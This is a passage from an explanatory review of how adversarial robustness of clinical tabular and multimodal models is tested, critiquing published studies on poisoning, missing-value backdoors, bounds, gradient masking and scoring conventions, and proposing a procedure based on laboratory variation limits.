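Another test in the audit started from a correctly classified record and moved towards the nearest record of the opposite class, in up to 100 steps of 0.05. The score rose with the number of steps needed to change the prediction. The same logistic regression scored 0.974, which suggests almost total robustness. The units probably explain both results. A hundred steps of 0.05 cover a distance of only 5, so the search would usually stop long before it reached a tumour whose nuclei had a very different area.

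### A Parkinson's study that attacked the training data

The word "adversarial" can also refer to attacks that don't produce adversarial examples. In *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions*, Muhammad, Ghergherehchi and colleagues (2026) trained models to distinguish patients with Parkinson's disease from healthy people, using data on about 1,080 people. In one attack, called poisoning, they reversed the diagnosis in 5% of the training records. In another, called label leakage, they gave both the training and test records a yes/no column that matched a sensitive characteristic, such as sex, 90% of the time.

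The study's results concern mistakes in the training labels and an unwanted extra column, which are problems for hospitals too. Neither attack searched for a small change to a patient's record that would make a trained model err, so the study provides no evidence about robustness to adversarial examples. The attacks also raise few questions about rounding, derived columns or whether altered records describe plausible patients.

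Even these results are hard to interpret. The study also tested a preparation step meant to make the models fairer to different groups, and the table captions label the columns as results "without" and "with" that step. The text, however, treats the same columns as results before and after the attack. These are the accuracies from the analysis by race:

| Model and condition | "Without" | "With" |
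|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, no attack | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Decision tree, reversed diagnoses | 81.5% | 71.1% |
| Random forest, no attack | 84.9% | 73.5% |
| Random forest, added column | 88.5% | 60.5% |

If the text is right, reversing the diagnoses lowered the decision tree's accuracy by 10.4 percentage points. If the captions are right, it lowered accuracy by 0.6 points without the fairness step and 3.5 with it, and most of the apparent damage came from the fairness step. The captions would also mean that the added column raised the random forest's accuracy from 84.9% to 88.5% without the fairness step.

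Other figures in the tables contradict one another. For the decision tree with reversed diagnoses, the "without" column gives a recall of 71.1% and a true positive rate of 0.05, but both terms mean the share of patients with the disease whom the model detects. The true negative rate, the share of healthy people it classifies correctly, is 0.03. Accuracy must lie between the true positive and true negative rates, so the reported 81.5% can't be consistent with them. Muhammad and colleagues' figures therefore can't support a reliable estimate of the damage from either attack.

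### When a missing value is information

The added column in the Parkinson's study was artificial, but clinical tables often contain real extra columns that record which values were measured, and attacks overlook them. Doctors order tests for a reason, so a model can learn from the fact that a test was done as well as from its result.

*Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) studies models that use 17 variables recorded over 48 hours of intensive care to predict death. On average, 57% of the cells in these records are empty. The software fills an empty cell with the previous value or, if there is none, with a standard one, such as 59 mmHg for diastolic pressure. It also creates a mask, a second 48 × 17 table that marks each value as measured or filled in. The model receives both tables.

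In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later uses it to control the model's predictions. Joe and colleagues used a pattern of missing values, which they added to some training records while reversing those records' outcomes. The trained models tended to predict the attacker's chosen outcome for records with that pattern, and a linear model did so 98% of the time when only 0.4% of the training records carried it. The attack shows that a model can base its predictions on which values were measured, but it doesn't show that the pattern alone can fool a model trained on unaltered data.

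The invented patient shows how this could matter without tampered training data. Her lactate was not measured, so the model receives a scaled value of 0 and a missing-value flag of 1. Suppose the model is a logistic regression that has learned weights of +0.5 for scaled lactate and −0.6 for the flag, and that it puts her risk of death at 30%. The flag's weight is negative because doctors tended not to order the test for patients who looked well.

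The hospital then starts measuring lactate in everyone with pneumonia, and her result is 2.0 mmol/L. This is exactly average, so the scaled value stays at 0, but the flag changes from 1 to 0, which raises her score by 0.6. Her predicted risk rises to 44%, although her condition hasn't changed and the result is unremarkable. The higher estimate is unjustified because a lactate test is no longer a sign that a doctor was worried, as it was among earlier patients.

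Losing a result can have the opposite effect. Suppose another patient has a lactate of 4.0 mmol/L and a predicted risk of 50%. If her result disappears from the record, the scaled value drops from 1.33 to 0 and the flag changes to 1. Her score falls by 0.67 + 0.6 = 1.27, which lowers her predicted risk to 22%. The flag accounts for almost half of the drop in her score.

To simulate a lost result, an attack has to change the value and its flag together and recalculate any filled-in values that depend on the lost one. A mask with 816 entries also has 2⁸¹⁶ possible versions, many of which would look strange, such as one where nobody recorded a patient's heart rate for two days. Joe and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on real masks to create patterns that looked ordinary.

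Several of the attacks above could not have tested this weakness. Sun and colleagues filled gaps in the measurements without telling the model which values were filled in. Krivonosov and colleagues included only patients with complete information on age, smoking and existing conditions. In an adaptive questionnaire, by contrast, changing one answer can change which questions come next, and so which answers are missing.

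### Combining records with images

Some clinical models use both an image and information from the patient's record. An attacker can make many tiny changes to the image without altering the record. Whether this succeeds depends on how much weight the model gives to each source.

Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, tested models that classify patients as normal or abnormal from chest X-rays and written reports. The dataset had 3,999 entries. The reports are free text, so the results don't cover models that combine X-rays with columns of laboratory values.

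They compared three ways of combining the sources. Early fusion joins the features extracted from the images and text, and trains all parts of the model together. Late fusion trains an image model and a text model separately, then trains a final layer to weigh their outputs. An ensemble adds the two models' outputs. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The second column gives the score of the image or text model alone when its input was attacked.

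| Attack | Attacked source alone | Early fusion | Late fusion | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.9 | 93.7 | 91.9 |
| Projected gradient descent on X-rays, ε = 0.03 | 0.0 | 90.5 | 92.3 | 14.7 |
| Projected gradient descent on X-rays, ε = 0.2 | 0.0 | 18.7 | 83.5 | 4.0 |
| Synonyms in the text | 37.3 | 49.6 | 33.0 | 57.2 |
| X-rays (ε = 0.03) and synonyms | – | 12.5 | 31.3 | 0.7 |

Late fusion withstood attacks on the X-rays far better than the image model alone, and Mozhegova and colleagues conclude that combining sources makes models more robust. But the text included the radiologist's conclusion, such as "No acute pulmonary disease", which often reveals the answer. A model that relies mainly on this text will hardly change its prediction when the X-ray is altered, or when it shows a real abnormality that the report omits.

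When the attack changed the text instead, late fusion scored 33.0, slightly worse than the text model alone. Early fusion and the ensemble did better than the text model, so the X-rays gave them some protection. The ensemble was the most robust to altered text but the least robust to altered X-rays.

The altered reports were often nonsense. One published example describes the lungs as "authorize" and contains the words "unmortgaged" and "cadaverous". A radiologist would notice these at once.

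## What a successful or a failed attack shows about a model

The altered X-ray reports in the previous section fooled a model with text that no radiologist would write, so it isn't clear how much their success reveals about the model. People may wrongly conclude that a model is robust when an attack failed because the search was poor, or that it is fragile when an attack succeeded with records that were impossible or described patients whose correct answer had changed.

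### Upper and lower bounds

A model's true robust accuracy, R, is the share of patients for whom it gives the right answer and no permitted change makes it wrong. An attack tries only some of the permitted changes. If one of them fools the model, that patient definitely doesn't count towards R. If none does, a different change might still fool it. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on R, as long as every success is a genuine adversarial example. A proof that no permitted change can fool the model gives a lower bound:

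share of patients proven safe ≤ R ≤ accuracy under attack

A weak search can leave the upper bound on a model's accuracy under attack far too high. When TabNet was tested on predicting deaths in intensive care, one attack left it with 76.0% accuracy and a better one left it with 5.3%. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* reports that an RLN model kept 94.0% accuracy on botnet data after 100 rounds of evolutionary search but fell below 40% after 200 rounds.

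Simonetto and colleagues call the malware detectors in TabularBench "completely robust" because the networks kept 92% to 99% accuracy under attack. But each file has 24,222 features, and the evolutionary search tries only about 10,000 altered versions of each file, too few to change every feature once on its own. The networks may be robust, or the search may have been too small to find their weaknesses.

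Different attacks also miss different records. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* compared its gradient attack, its evolutionary attack and the graph search by Kireev and colleagues. The gradient attack fooled models on 477 records where the other two failed, the evolutionary attack on 953, and the graph search on only five. Counting a record as robust only if every attack failed on it therefore gives a tighter upper bound on robustness than the best single attack does.

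Upper bounds can also mislead when testers compare models. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared neural networks with kernel machines, which base each prediction on how similar a new input is to the training examples. It used attacks to estimate the smallest change that would fool each model on 388 pictures of clothing. For most pictures, the estimate was larger for a kernel machine than for an ordinary neural network.

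Each estimate is only an upper bound on the smallest change, and it may be looser for one model than for another. Suppose the true smallest changes are 1.0 for model A and 1.5 for model B, but the attack finds changes of 2.0 and 1.6. Model A then looks more robust than model B, although it is less robust. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their main attacks were tuned to neural networks and might overstate the robustness of kernel machines. They think this is unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth loss surfaces.

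### Proving that no adversarial example exists

For a single decision tree, it is straightforward to prove that no attack within a given budget can succeed on a patient's record. Each leaf covers a box of records, such as those with creatinine above 1.45 mg/dL and haemoglobin below 10.05 g/dL. For each leaf that gives the wrong answer, a program can calculate the smallest change that would move the record into its box. If all of these changes exceed the budget, no allowed change can make the tree misclassify the record.

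A tree ensemble computes its score by adding one leaf value from each tree. A quick check adds up the highest value each tree could return within the budget. If the total is below the cut-off for predicting death, no permitted change can make the model predict death. If the total is above the cut-off, the check is inconclusive, because there may be no single record that gets the highest value from every tree.

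An invented model has two trees and predicts death if their total is above zero. One tree returns +0.6 if creatinine is above 1.45 and −0.5 otherwise. The other returns +0.4 if creatinine is below 1.35 and −0.7 otherwise. The patient's creatinine is 1.4, and the budget allows any value from 1.3 to 1.5. The quick check adds each tree's highest output, 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, so it can't rule out a prediction of death. But creatinine can't be above 1.45 and below 1.35 at once. The total is −0.1 at either end of the range and −1.2 in the middle, so the model predicts survival for every allowed value.

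The exact optimisation by Kantchelian and colleagues considers all the trees together and would settle this case, but it can be slow for large ensembles. At the 375 seconds per image it took on the digit classifier described earlier, 1,000 patients would take more than four days. A solver that runs out of time can often still report a distance within which it has ruled out adversarial examples.

Proofs for neural networks face a similar trade-off between speed and precision. Many networks consist of units that calculate a weighted sum and replace negative results with zero. A quick method works out the range of values each unit could take within the budget. Suppose a small network receives scaled creatinine c and scaled systolic pressure s, and calculates

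h₁ = max(0, c − s + 0.5)
h₂ = max(0, c − s + 0.3)
score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.25

The model predicts death if the score is above zero. The invented patient from the first section has c = s = −0.1. If each input can change by up to 0.1, then h₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and h₂ between 0.1 and 0.5. Combining the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂ gives a score of 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.25 = 0.35, so the method can't rule out a prediction of death. But h₁ and h₂ rise and fall together, always 0.2 apart, so the true score stays at −0.05.

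An exact method treats each combination of active and zero units as a separate case, because the network is linear within each one. Here both units stay active, so there is only one case. If 20 units could be either active or zero, there would be up to about a million cases, and with 100 units, up to about 10³⁰. Solvers can discard many cases without examining them, but exact checks still work best for small networks and small budgets. Yadav and colleagues note that proofs are hard for neural networks and kernel machines, which have non-convex decision boundaries, so they relied on attacks.

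A proof of robustness can leave out the rules that tie columns together. These rules can only remove adversarial examples, so the lower bound still holds without them, though it may be too cautious. An attack that ignores the rules can make a model look worse than it is on valid records, because some of the adversarial examples it finds may be impossible records.

A proof that a prediction stays the same when the input changes also doesn't show that it should stay the same. Tramèr and colleagues' provably stable digit classifier often kept the original label even when the image had been changed so that people saw a different digit. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* and TabularBench report only attacks, so their results for predicting intensive-care deaths give upper bounds on robust accuracy but no useful lower bounds.

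### Gradient masking

Gradient masking can make a model resist gradient attacks without making it robust. The model's gradient is zero or points in an unhelpful direction, so an attack that follows it fails even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

Multiplying a model's weights by a constant can make an attack fail without making the model any harder to fool. Suppose a logistic regression gives the correct class for a patient a score of 2, or a probability of 88%. The gradient of the loss is proportional to the remaining 12%, the probability of the wrong class. If someone multiplies all the weights and the constant term by 100, every predicted class stays the same, but the patient's score becomes 200. The probability of the wrong class falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The gradient is then also zero, so the fast gradient sign method leaves the record unchanged.

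Hospital software can also mask gradients by accident. If it groups ages into decades before passing them to a model, the gradient for age is zero at 67, even though raising it to 70 might change the prediction. Decision trees have the same problem with almost every column.

Yadav and colleagues checked for masking by running both projected gradient descent and SPSA, a gradient-free attack. SPSA changes all the inputs by small random amounts, compares the model's outputs and estimates which way to move the inputs. The table gives the accuracy of two random feature classifiers, which are faster approximations of kernel machines. The Laplacian version classified handwritten Japanese characters, and the Gaussian version classified pictures of clothing.

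| Budget per pixel | Laplacian, gradient attack | Laplacian, SPSA | Gaussian, gradient attack | Gaussian, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| 1/255 | 87.2% | 77.1% | 84.6% | 85.7% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% | 42.9% | 49.2% |
| 20/255 | 81.1% | 8.6% | 6.9% | 16.0% |
| 55/255 | 59.4% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

An attack with access to the gradient has more information than SPSA and would normally do more damage, as it did to the Gaussian classifier. But SPSA did far more damage to the Laplacian classifier. A tester who used only the gradient attack with a budget of 8/255 would have reported 84.6% robust accuracy, when the true figure was at most 30.1%. Yadav and colleagues attribute the difference to the very high frequencies in some of the Laplacian classifier's random features. These probably make its output rise and fall over short distances, so the slope at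 one point is of little use for predicting the output nearby.

If a gradient-free attack does better than a gradient attack, the gradient attack was inadequate. If it does worse, gradient masking is less likely but still possible, because both attacks may have searched poorly.

### Scoring one attack on 1,000 patients

Even with a thorough search, robust accuracy depends on which successful attacks the tester counts. Suppose a model classifies 850 of 1,000 patients correctly, and an attack changes its answer for 400 of those. In 250 of the 400, the altered record breaks a rule, for example because the mean arterial pressure doesn't match the blood pressure. Clinicians review the other 150 and judge that the change alters the correct answer in 60 of them, which leaves 90 genuine adversarial examples.

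| Changed predictions that count as errors | Patients still counted as correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 850 − 400 = 450 | 45% |
| The 150 on valid records | 850 − 150 = 700 | 70% |
| The 90 on valid records with the same correct answer | 850 − 90 = 760 | 76% |

All three rows use the same model and the same attack. The gap of 31 percentage points is also much larger than the sampling error, which is about 3 points either way for 1,000 patients.

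The 76% is an upper bound on R because the model was already wrong about 150 patients and the attack found genuine failures for another 90. For the other 310 patients whose predictions changed, the attack found records that didn't count, but a search that obeyed the rules and kept the correct answer the same might find valid ones. If it succeeded for all 310, the bound would fall to 45%, and it could fall further if the search also fooled the model on some of the remaining 450. The 70% could fall in the same way. If a proof of robustness covered 300 of the 450, the tester would know that R lies between 30% and 76%.

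The clinicians in this example reviewed only the records that changed the model's answer. Some of the records from the 450 failed attempts may also have described much sicker patients, for whom the model should have changed its answer. This scoring counts the model's unchanged answers for those patients as robustness.

### How published studies score invalid records

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* and TabularBench treat an invalid record as a failed attack. Simonetto and colleagues explain that they replace it with the original record and count that as correctly classified. This corresponds to the 70% in the example and keeps every patient in the calculation. It suits a system that rejects records that break its rules. But rejecting a record isn't the same as predicting correctly, since an intensive-care patient whose record is quarantined has no risk estimate.

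This convention can also make a model look more robust than it is when the attack is weak. If all 400 changed predictions in the example had come from invalid records, the model would have kept its 85%, even if valid adversarial examples existed.

Yadav and colleagues instead report accuracy only on the altered records that comply with the rules. In the example, excluding only the 250 invalid successes gives an accuracy of 450/750, or 60%. But the attack's failed attempts can be invalid too. If 300 of the 450 failed attempts are invalid, excluding them as well lowers accuracy to 150/450, or 33%, even though none of them fooled the model.

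They applied CaFA, the rule-mining attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues, to phishing, bank-marketing and census data. For the phishing and bank-marketing data, the table gives accuracy on records that comply with the rules after the solver repairs them. The recursive feature machine is a kernel machine that also learns which columns matter most.

| Data and budget | Neural network | Kernel machine | Recursive feature machine |
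|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, 0.01 | 42.0% | 31.1% | 63.5% |
| Phishing, 0.03 | 38.1% | 36.8% | 56.4% |
| Phishing, 0.075 | 31.5% | 32.2% | 41.8% |
| Bank marketing, 0.01 | 84.3% | 85.7% | 75.0% |
| Bank marketing, 0.03 | 80.8% | 85.6% | 66.2% |
| Bank marketing, 0.075 | 64.6% | 85.9% | 70.8% |

On each dataset, only one of the two kernel models beat the neural network at every budget, and it was a different one each time, although Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust on both datasets. Some accuracies also rose with the budget. The kernel machine's accuracy on the phishing data, for example, rose from 31.1% to 36.8%. Before the repair step, the neural network's accuracy on the bank data was higher under attack (90.3%) than without an attack (87.8%).

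The 90.3% most likely reflects a change in the set of records. If the model gets rule-breaking records wrong more often than the others, removing them raises its accuracy. Each model can also end up being scored on different patients or, here, different customers and web pages. The published table doesn't give the number of compliant records behind each percentage, so it can't be used to rank the models reliably.

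### AURORA's penalty for unrealistic records

AURORA, an open-source testing tool by Silva and colleagues, gives unrealistic successes less weight instead of none. They demonstrated it on one CatBoost model, a tree ensemble that classified network traffic as normal or as one of several kinds of attack. The model used only four features: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection state.

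Researchers tested two similar image attacks, HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack, on 1,000 connections, both in their original form and in versions that repaired each record afterwards by rounding values that must be whole numbers and keeping one value for each categorical column. A2PM is an attack for tabular data that stays within limits set for each column.

| Attack | Predictions changed | After the realism penalty |
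|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, original | 81.8% | 0.12% |
| HopSkipJump, repaired | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack, original | 68.8% | 0.1% |
| Boundary Attack, repaired | 9.4% | 10.2% |
| A2PM | 89.2% | 89.2% |

The original HopSkipJump gave the connection state values as high as 247,739 in entries that can only be 0 or 1. Counting all its successes would greatly overstate what it shows about valid records. But the 42.9% from the repaired version didn't show how fragile the model was either, since A2PM changed 89.2% of predictions. The repair came after the search had finished, so it could undo successes that a search within the rules might have kept. (The 10.2% for Boundary Attack must be an error, since the penalty can only lower a result.)

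AURORA measures the distance between two records by combining straight-line distance for numbers with the number of changed one-hot entries for categories. It compares the result with a threshold

T = 2C + |median of column 1| + |median of column 2| + …

where C is the number of categorical columns, and the medians are those of the scaled numeric columns. If a change exceeds the threshold by x, its weight is

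- 1, if x = 0
- 1 − 0.9x/T, if x is between 0 and T
- T / (20(x − T/2)), if x is greater than T.

For the original HopSkipJump, the threshold was 4.03 and the median distance was 147.22, so x is 143.19 and the weight is about 0.0014. Multiplying 81.8% by this weight gives the reported 0.12%. AURORA therefore seems to have applied a single weight to the whole batch. If so, a few realistic adversarial examples among many absurd ones would also be discounted almost entirely.

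The tool then combines three measures into a score out of 100:

score = 100 − (targeted success + changed predictions + loss of accuracy) / 3

The first two measures include the penalty, and the third is the percentage fall in accuracy. The worst-case version of AURORA uses the highest value of each measure across the attacks. With the original image attacks, the score was 100 − (0.14 + 0.12 + 81.07) / 3 = 73, which AURORA labels "robust". With A2PM and the repaired attacks, it was 100 − (84.53 + 89.2 + 88.62) / 3 = 13, or "not robust".

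Silva and colleagues present the score of 73 as a warning that unsuitable attacks can make a fragile model look safe. That score would have been close to 100 if the penalty had also applied to the loss of accuracy. AURORA's standard score instead averages the attacks, which gives a reassuring 65 even for the suitable set. That average includes an attack that found no adversarial examples, so adding a useless attack can improve a model's score.

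The threshold is too high for patient records. Of the 4.03 in this test, 4 came from the two categorical columns, so an attack could change both without penalty. For a patient table with one categorical column, the threshold would be at least 2. If the numeric columns are measured in standard deviations, as in the invented record, an attack could raise creatinine from 1.4 to 3.4 mg/dL without penalty, even though the higher value describes a patient whose kidneys are failing.

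The penalty for an invalid category also applies only to records already past the threshold. Deleting a patient's diagnosis changes one entry from 1 to 0, a distance of 1, so the record keeps its full weight even though it has no diagnosis.

AURORA doesn't check whether the values in different columns are consistent with each other. Silva and colleagues leave that to future work. In network data, only some protocols can reset a connection, so a permitted protocol and a permitted state can still form an impossible pair. In the invented patient's record, AURORA would accept a mean arterial pressure that contradicts the blood pressure reading.

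It also doesn't check whether the correct answer has changed. A2PM's median distance was 2.05, about the size of one category change. With only four features, a different connection state might describe a different kind of traffic. The score of 13 may therefore be too low, although it comes from the most suitable attack in the test.

### Model rankings in TabularBench

The choice of attack can also change which model looks best. In TabularBench, Simonetto and colleagues tested more than 200 networks with attacks that obeyed the rules between columns and attacks that ignored them. These are the results for intensive-care patients who died, after standard training:

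| Network | Unaltered | Attack ignores the rules | Attack obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 77.6% | 77.3% | 63.8% |
| RLN | 77.5% | 77.1% | 60.9% |
| VIME | 72.3% | 71.3% | 50.3% |
| TabTransformer | 75.5% | 74.6% | 45.9% |
| TabNet | 79.7% | 73.1% | 5.3% |

(A shorter table in the same paper gives STG 50.3% under the last attack, the same as VIME, which is probably a copying error.)

An attack without rules should do at least as much damage as one with rules. It appears to do less here because the scoring counts its invalid successes as correct classifications. A hospital that relied on the attack without rules would rate TabNet slightly above VIME, but under the attack with rules, VIME still detects half of the deaths and TabNet detects almost none.

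The results of the two attacks agree to some extent. Simonetto and colleagues write that there is "no relation" between them after standard training, but their appendix gives correlations of 0.62 for intensive care and 0.46 for phishing, both too strong to be easily explained by chance. The intensive-care correlation falls to about 0.44 without two TabNet networks trained with added synthetic records. The correlations of 0.15 for credit and 0.22 for botnet data could be chance. After adversarial training, the correlation for intensive care was 0.91, so an attack that ignores the rules may be enough to rank networks trained this way roughly, though not to measure their robustness.

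On the intensive-care data, the correlation between accuracy on unaltered records and robustness was 0.03 after standard training and 0.79 after adversarial training. Part of the higher correlation may come from some networks predicting death more often, which raises both accuracy and robustness because both were measured only on patients who died.

One TabNet network, trained on adversarial examples and synthetic records, detected 100% of deaths even under attack because it predicted death for every patient. Its overall accuracy was 9%. The TabNet network described earlier, whose detection of deaths rose to 98.4% after adversarial training, had an overall accuracy of 10.4%, so it classified fewer than 2% of survivors correctly.

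Simonetto and colleagues left collapsed networks out of their main figures, but some of the networks they kept show milder shifts. The most robust of the remaining intensive-care networks, a version of STG, still detected 73.8% of deaths under attack. However, only 19% of its death predictions on unaltered records were correct, compared with 26% for the ordinary STG in the table.

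## How to test a clinical tabular model

Many of the misleading results described so far came from choices that testers made before the attack began. The procedure below makes those choices explicit and applies them to the invented 67-year-old woman with pneumonia. It uses the model from the section on decision trees, whose three small trees test creatinine, systolic pressure and haemoglobin. Her total is −1.2, and the model predicts death only when the total is above zero.

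### State the question and list what can change

A hospital usually wants to know something more specific than whether a model is robust, which is too vague to test. The specific question determines which input changes the test should allow.

| Question | What could change in her record | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone fool the model on purpose? | The diagnosis code, or any column if an intruder has access | What the chart supports, and who would notice |
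| Would a recording error fool it? | Creatinine of 1.4 typed as 14 or 4.1, or another patient's blood pressure | The kinds of error that staff and machines make, however large |
| Would the prediction hold if staff measured her again? | Blood pressure, haemoglobin, haematocrit and creatinine | Normal variation between repeated measurements |

A small perturbation budget is unsuitable for testing recording errors because these can be large. If a laboratory reports a patient's creatinine in micromoles per litre and the software expects mg/dL, a value that should be 1.4 is entered as 124. The best response is to reject the entry, so the test should include the software's input checks as well as the model.

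In the rest of this example, we test whether the prediction would hold if staff repeated her measurements. Her age, sex, diagnosis and ventilation therefore stay fixed, and her lactate stays missing. Blood pressure, haemoglobin, haematocrit and creatinine can vary, and the software recalculates mean arterial pressure.

A common mistake is to state one question and test another. Krivonosov and colleagues, for example, described changes to age and medical history as laboratory noise. Testers can detect this mistake by counting how often successful attacks altered each column. If most successes depended on a different age or an altered ventilation flag, they are not evidence that the model is vulnerable to measurement error.

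### Write the rules and try them on real patients

Clinicians should help write the constraints, and the tester should then check them against unaltered records before running any attack, because a plausible constraint can reject real records. In the invented table, for example, the software calculates mean arterial pressure from the blood pressure reading, but many bedside monitors measure it directly. A real patient with a pressure of 118/64 might have a recorded mean of 79, and a rule that requires the calculated value of 82 would reject her record.

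If many real patients break a rule, the rule is probably wrong. If only a few do, clinicians should look at those patients' records, which may contain typing errors or describe unusual cases. For example, someone on a heart-lung machine may have almost no difference between systolic and diastolic pressure.

Small failure rates also add up across rules. If a table has 31 rules that each hold for 99% of patients, and the failures are independent, only 0.99³¹, or 73%, of patients satisfy all of them. In the intensive-care data with 91,713 records, such rules would reject about 24,500 real patients.

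Overly strict rules make a model look more robust than it is. If an unaltered record already breaks a rule that the attack can't repair, every altered version is invalid too, and the usual scoring convention counts the patient as correctly classified. The tester can detect this by comparing robust accuracy between patients whose original records satisfy the rules and those whose records don't. If the rules are too loose, clinicians will later keep rejecting successful attacks for the same reason.

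### Set a limit for each column

Laboratories already have a way to judge whether two results from one patient differ by more than chance would explain. It combines analytical variation, which is the imprecision of the measurement, with within-subject biological variation, which is the normal fluctuation in a stable person. Both are coefficients of variation (CVs), meaning standard deviations expressed as a percentage of the average. The reference change value is

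RCV = z × √2 × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

where CV_A is the analytical variation, CV_I is the within-subject variation, and z is 1.96 for a 95% limit. The √2 is there because both results vary.

The European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (EFLM) keeps a database of within-subject variation. Its February 2026 estimate for creatinine was 4.4%, with a 95% interval of 2.3% to 5.0%, as quoted in *Effect of water intake on routine laboratory test parameters in healthy adults* (Zhai, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Most of the calculations in biologicalvariation.eu's *Meta Analysis for Creatinine* also give 4.4%. For haemoglobin, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of within-subject and between-subject biological variation estimates* (Coskun, Braga and colleagues, 2019) found 2.71%, with an interval of 1.72% to 2.80%. For potassium, *Medium-term biological variation of sodium, potassium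 and chloride in whole blood* (Sufrate-Vergara, Moreno-Parro and colleagues, 2026) found 4.0% in healthy people.

The invented record has no potassium, so the table assumes a value of 4.0 mmol/L.

| Measurement | Within-subject variation | Analytical variation | 95% limit | Limit for this patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 4.4% | 2.5% | 14.0% | 1.4 ± 0.20 mg/dL |
| Haemoglobin | 2.7% | 1.35% | 8.4% | 10.2 ± 0.85 g/dL |
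| Potassium | 4.0% | 3.6% | 14.9% | 4.0 ± 0.60 mmol/L |

*Moving percentage of failed delta checks* reports the analytical figure for creatinine, which comes from one laboratory's quality control. The haemoglobin figure is half the within-subject variation, a common target for laboratories. The potassium figure comes from Sufrate-Vergara and colleagues' own analyser. A hospital should replace all of these with figures from its own laboratory.

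With the standard deviations assumed earlier, these limits equal 0.20 standard deviations for creatinine, 0.43 for haemoglobin and 1.0 for potassium, so a single budget for all columns doesn't work. A budget of 0.20 would allow potassium only a fifth of its normal variation. A budget of 1.0 would let creatinine rise from 1.4 to 2.4 mg/dL, which would mean serious kidney injury.

### Why published limits differ

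Published limits for the same test can differ by almost a factor of two. For creatinine, *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* uses a limit of 19%, with z set at 2.58 to keep false alarms at or below 1%. A delta check compares a new result with the patient's previous one. *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* gives a 95% limit of 20.8%, using higher estimates of both kinds of variation. Zhai and colleagues allow a rise of 11.6% or a fall of 10.4%, with z at 1.64 and an analytical variation of 1.7%. For the invented patient, the upper limits range from 0.16 to 0.29 mg/dL above her recorded value, so the phrase "within normal laboratory variation" is not enough to define the budget in a report.

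Estimates of analytical variation also need checking. Zhai and colleagues report 4.1% for haemoglobin, which would widen the limit from 0.85 to 1.39 g/dL. But they report only 2.7% for haematocrit and 1.0% for the ratio of haemoglobin to haematocrit. Given the first two figures, the ratio must vary by at least 1.4%, even if the two measurements always rise and fall together. The three figures therefore can't all come from the same set of measurements. The researchers may have removed outliers separately for each test.

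The time between measurements also matters. Zhai and colleagues took five samples from each of 38 healthy students over two hours and found a within-subject variation of 2.9% for creatinine, below the database's 4.4%. In *Critical appraisal and meta-analysis of biological variation estimates for kidney related analytes*, Jonker, Aslan and colleagues (2020) saw no apparent difference between studies that sampled people at least weekly and those that sampled them monthly or less often. Intensive-care staff may measure creatinine several times a day, so the estimate from the shorter interval may suit their patients better.

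Healthy volunteers may also be a poor guide to sick patients. Sufrate-Vergara and colleagues measured potassium weekly for 12 weeks in 26 healthy people and 18 stable patients on haemodialysis, which filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Within-subject variation was 4.0% in the healthy group and 6.8% in the dialysis group, or 4.5% and 9.6% by a second statistical method. At a potassium of 4.0 mmol/L, the 95% limit for a dialysis patient would be 0.84 mmol/L by the first method and 1.08 mmol/L by the second. Dialysis patients also differed so much from one another that an average doesn't represent them well. Their median age was 78, against 35 in the healthy group, so kidney disease may not explain all of the difference between the groups.

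Greater variation in sicker patients' lab results doesn't by itself justify wider limits on how far an attack can change those results. Jonker and colleagues report high creatinine variation after kidney transplants and heart attacks, but it was unclear whether those patients were stable. If a patient's kidneys are recovering, two results a day apart reflect different states of health. A limit based on that variation would let the attack change the condition the record describes, so the original outcome might no longer be the correct label.

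A tester can run the attack twice, once allowing for both biological and analytical variation and once for analytical variation alone. The second run shows only whether the prediction would hold if the laboratory repeated the test on the same blood sample. The largest change allowed in creatinine then falls from 0.20 to 0.10 mg/dL, and in haemoglobin from 0.85 to 0.38 g/dL.

Even the wider limits may be too narrow on a busy ward. *Physiological Rhythms and Biological Variation of Biomolecules* includes in total variation the pre-analytical variation that arises before the sample reaches the analyser. Studies of biological variation use strict protocols to keep this part small. Zhai and colleagues found that an hour after 33 students drank half a litre of water, their creatinine had fallen by an average of 2.8%, platelets by 4.2% and haemoglobin by 1.7%. Most of these changes were well within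 normal variation, but all were in the same direction, whereas simulations often give each column an independent error.

### Limit combinations as well as columns

Haemoglobin and haematocrit need a joint limit. Haematocrit varies by about 2.8% within a person, so if its analytical variation is 1.4%, the patient's value could range from 28.3% to 33.7%. Separate limits would allow a haemoglobin of 9.4 g/dL with a haematocrit of 33.7%, which lowers the haemoglobin-to-haematocrit ratio by 15%. But the EFLM database lists a within-subject variation of only 1.0% for this ratio. If its analytical variation is also 1.0%, the 95% limit is 3.9%, so her ratio of 32.9 g/dL can move only between 31.6 and 34.2 g/dL.

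A limit on the total change to a record stops an attack from pushing every measurement to its extreme at once. One way to calculate the total is to divide each change by the standard deviation of the difference between two repeated measurements, square the results and add them. For five independent quantities, such as creatinine, systolic pressure, diastolic pressure, haemoglobin and the haemoglobin ratio, 95% of repeated measurements give a total below 11.1.

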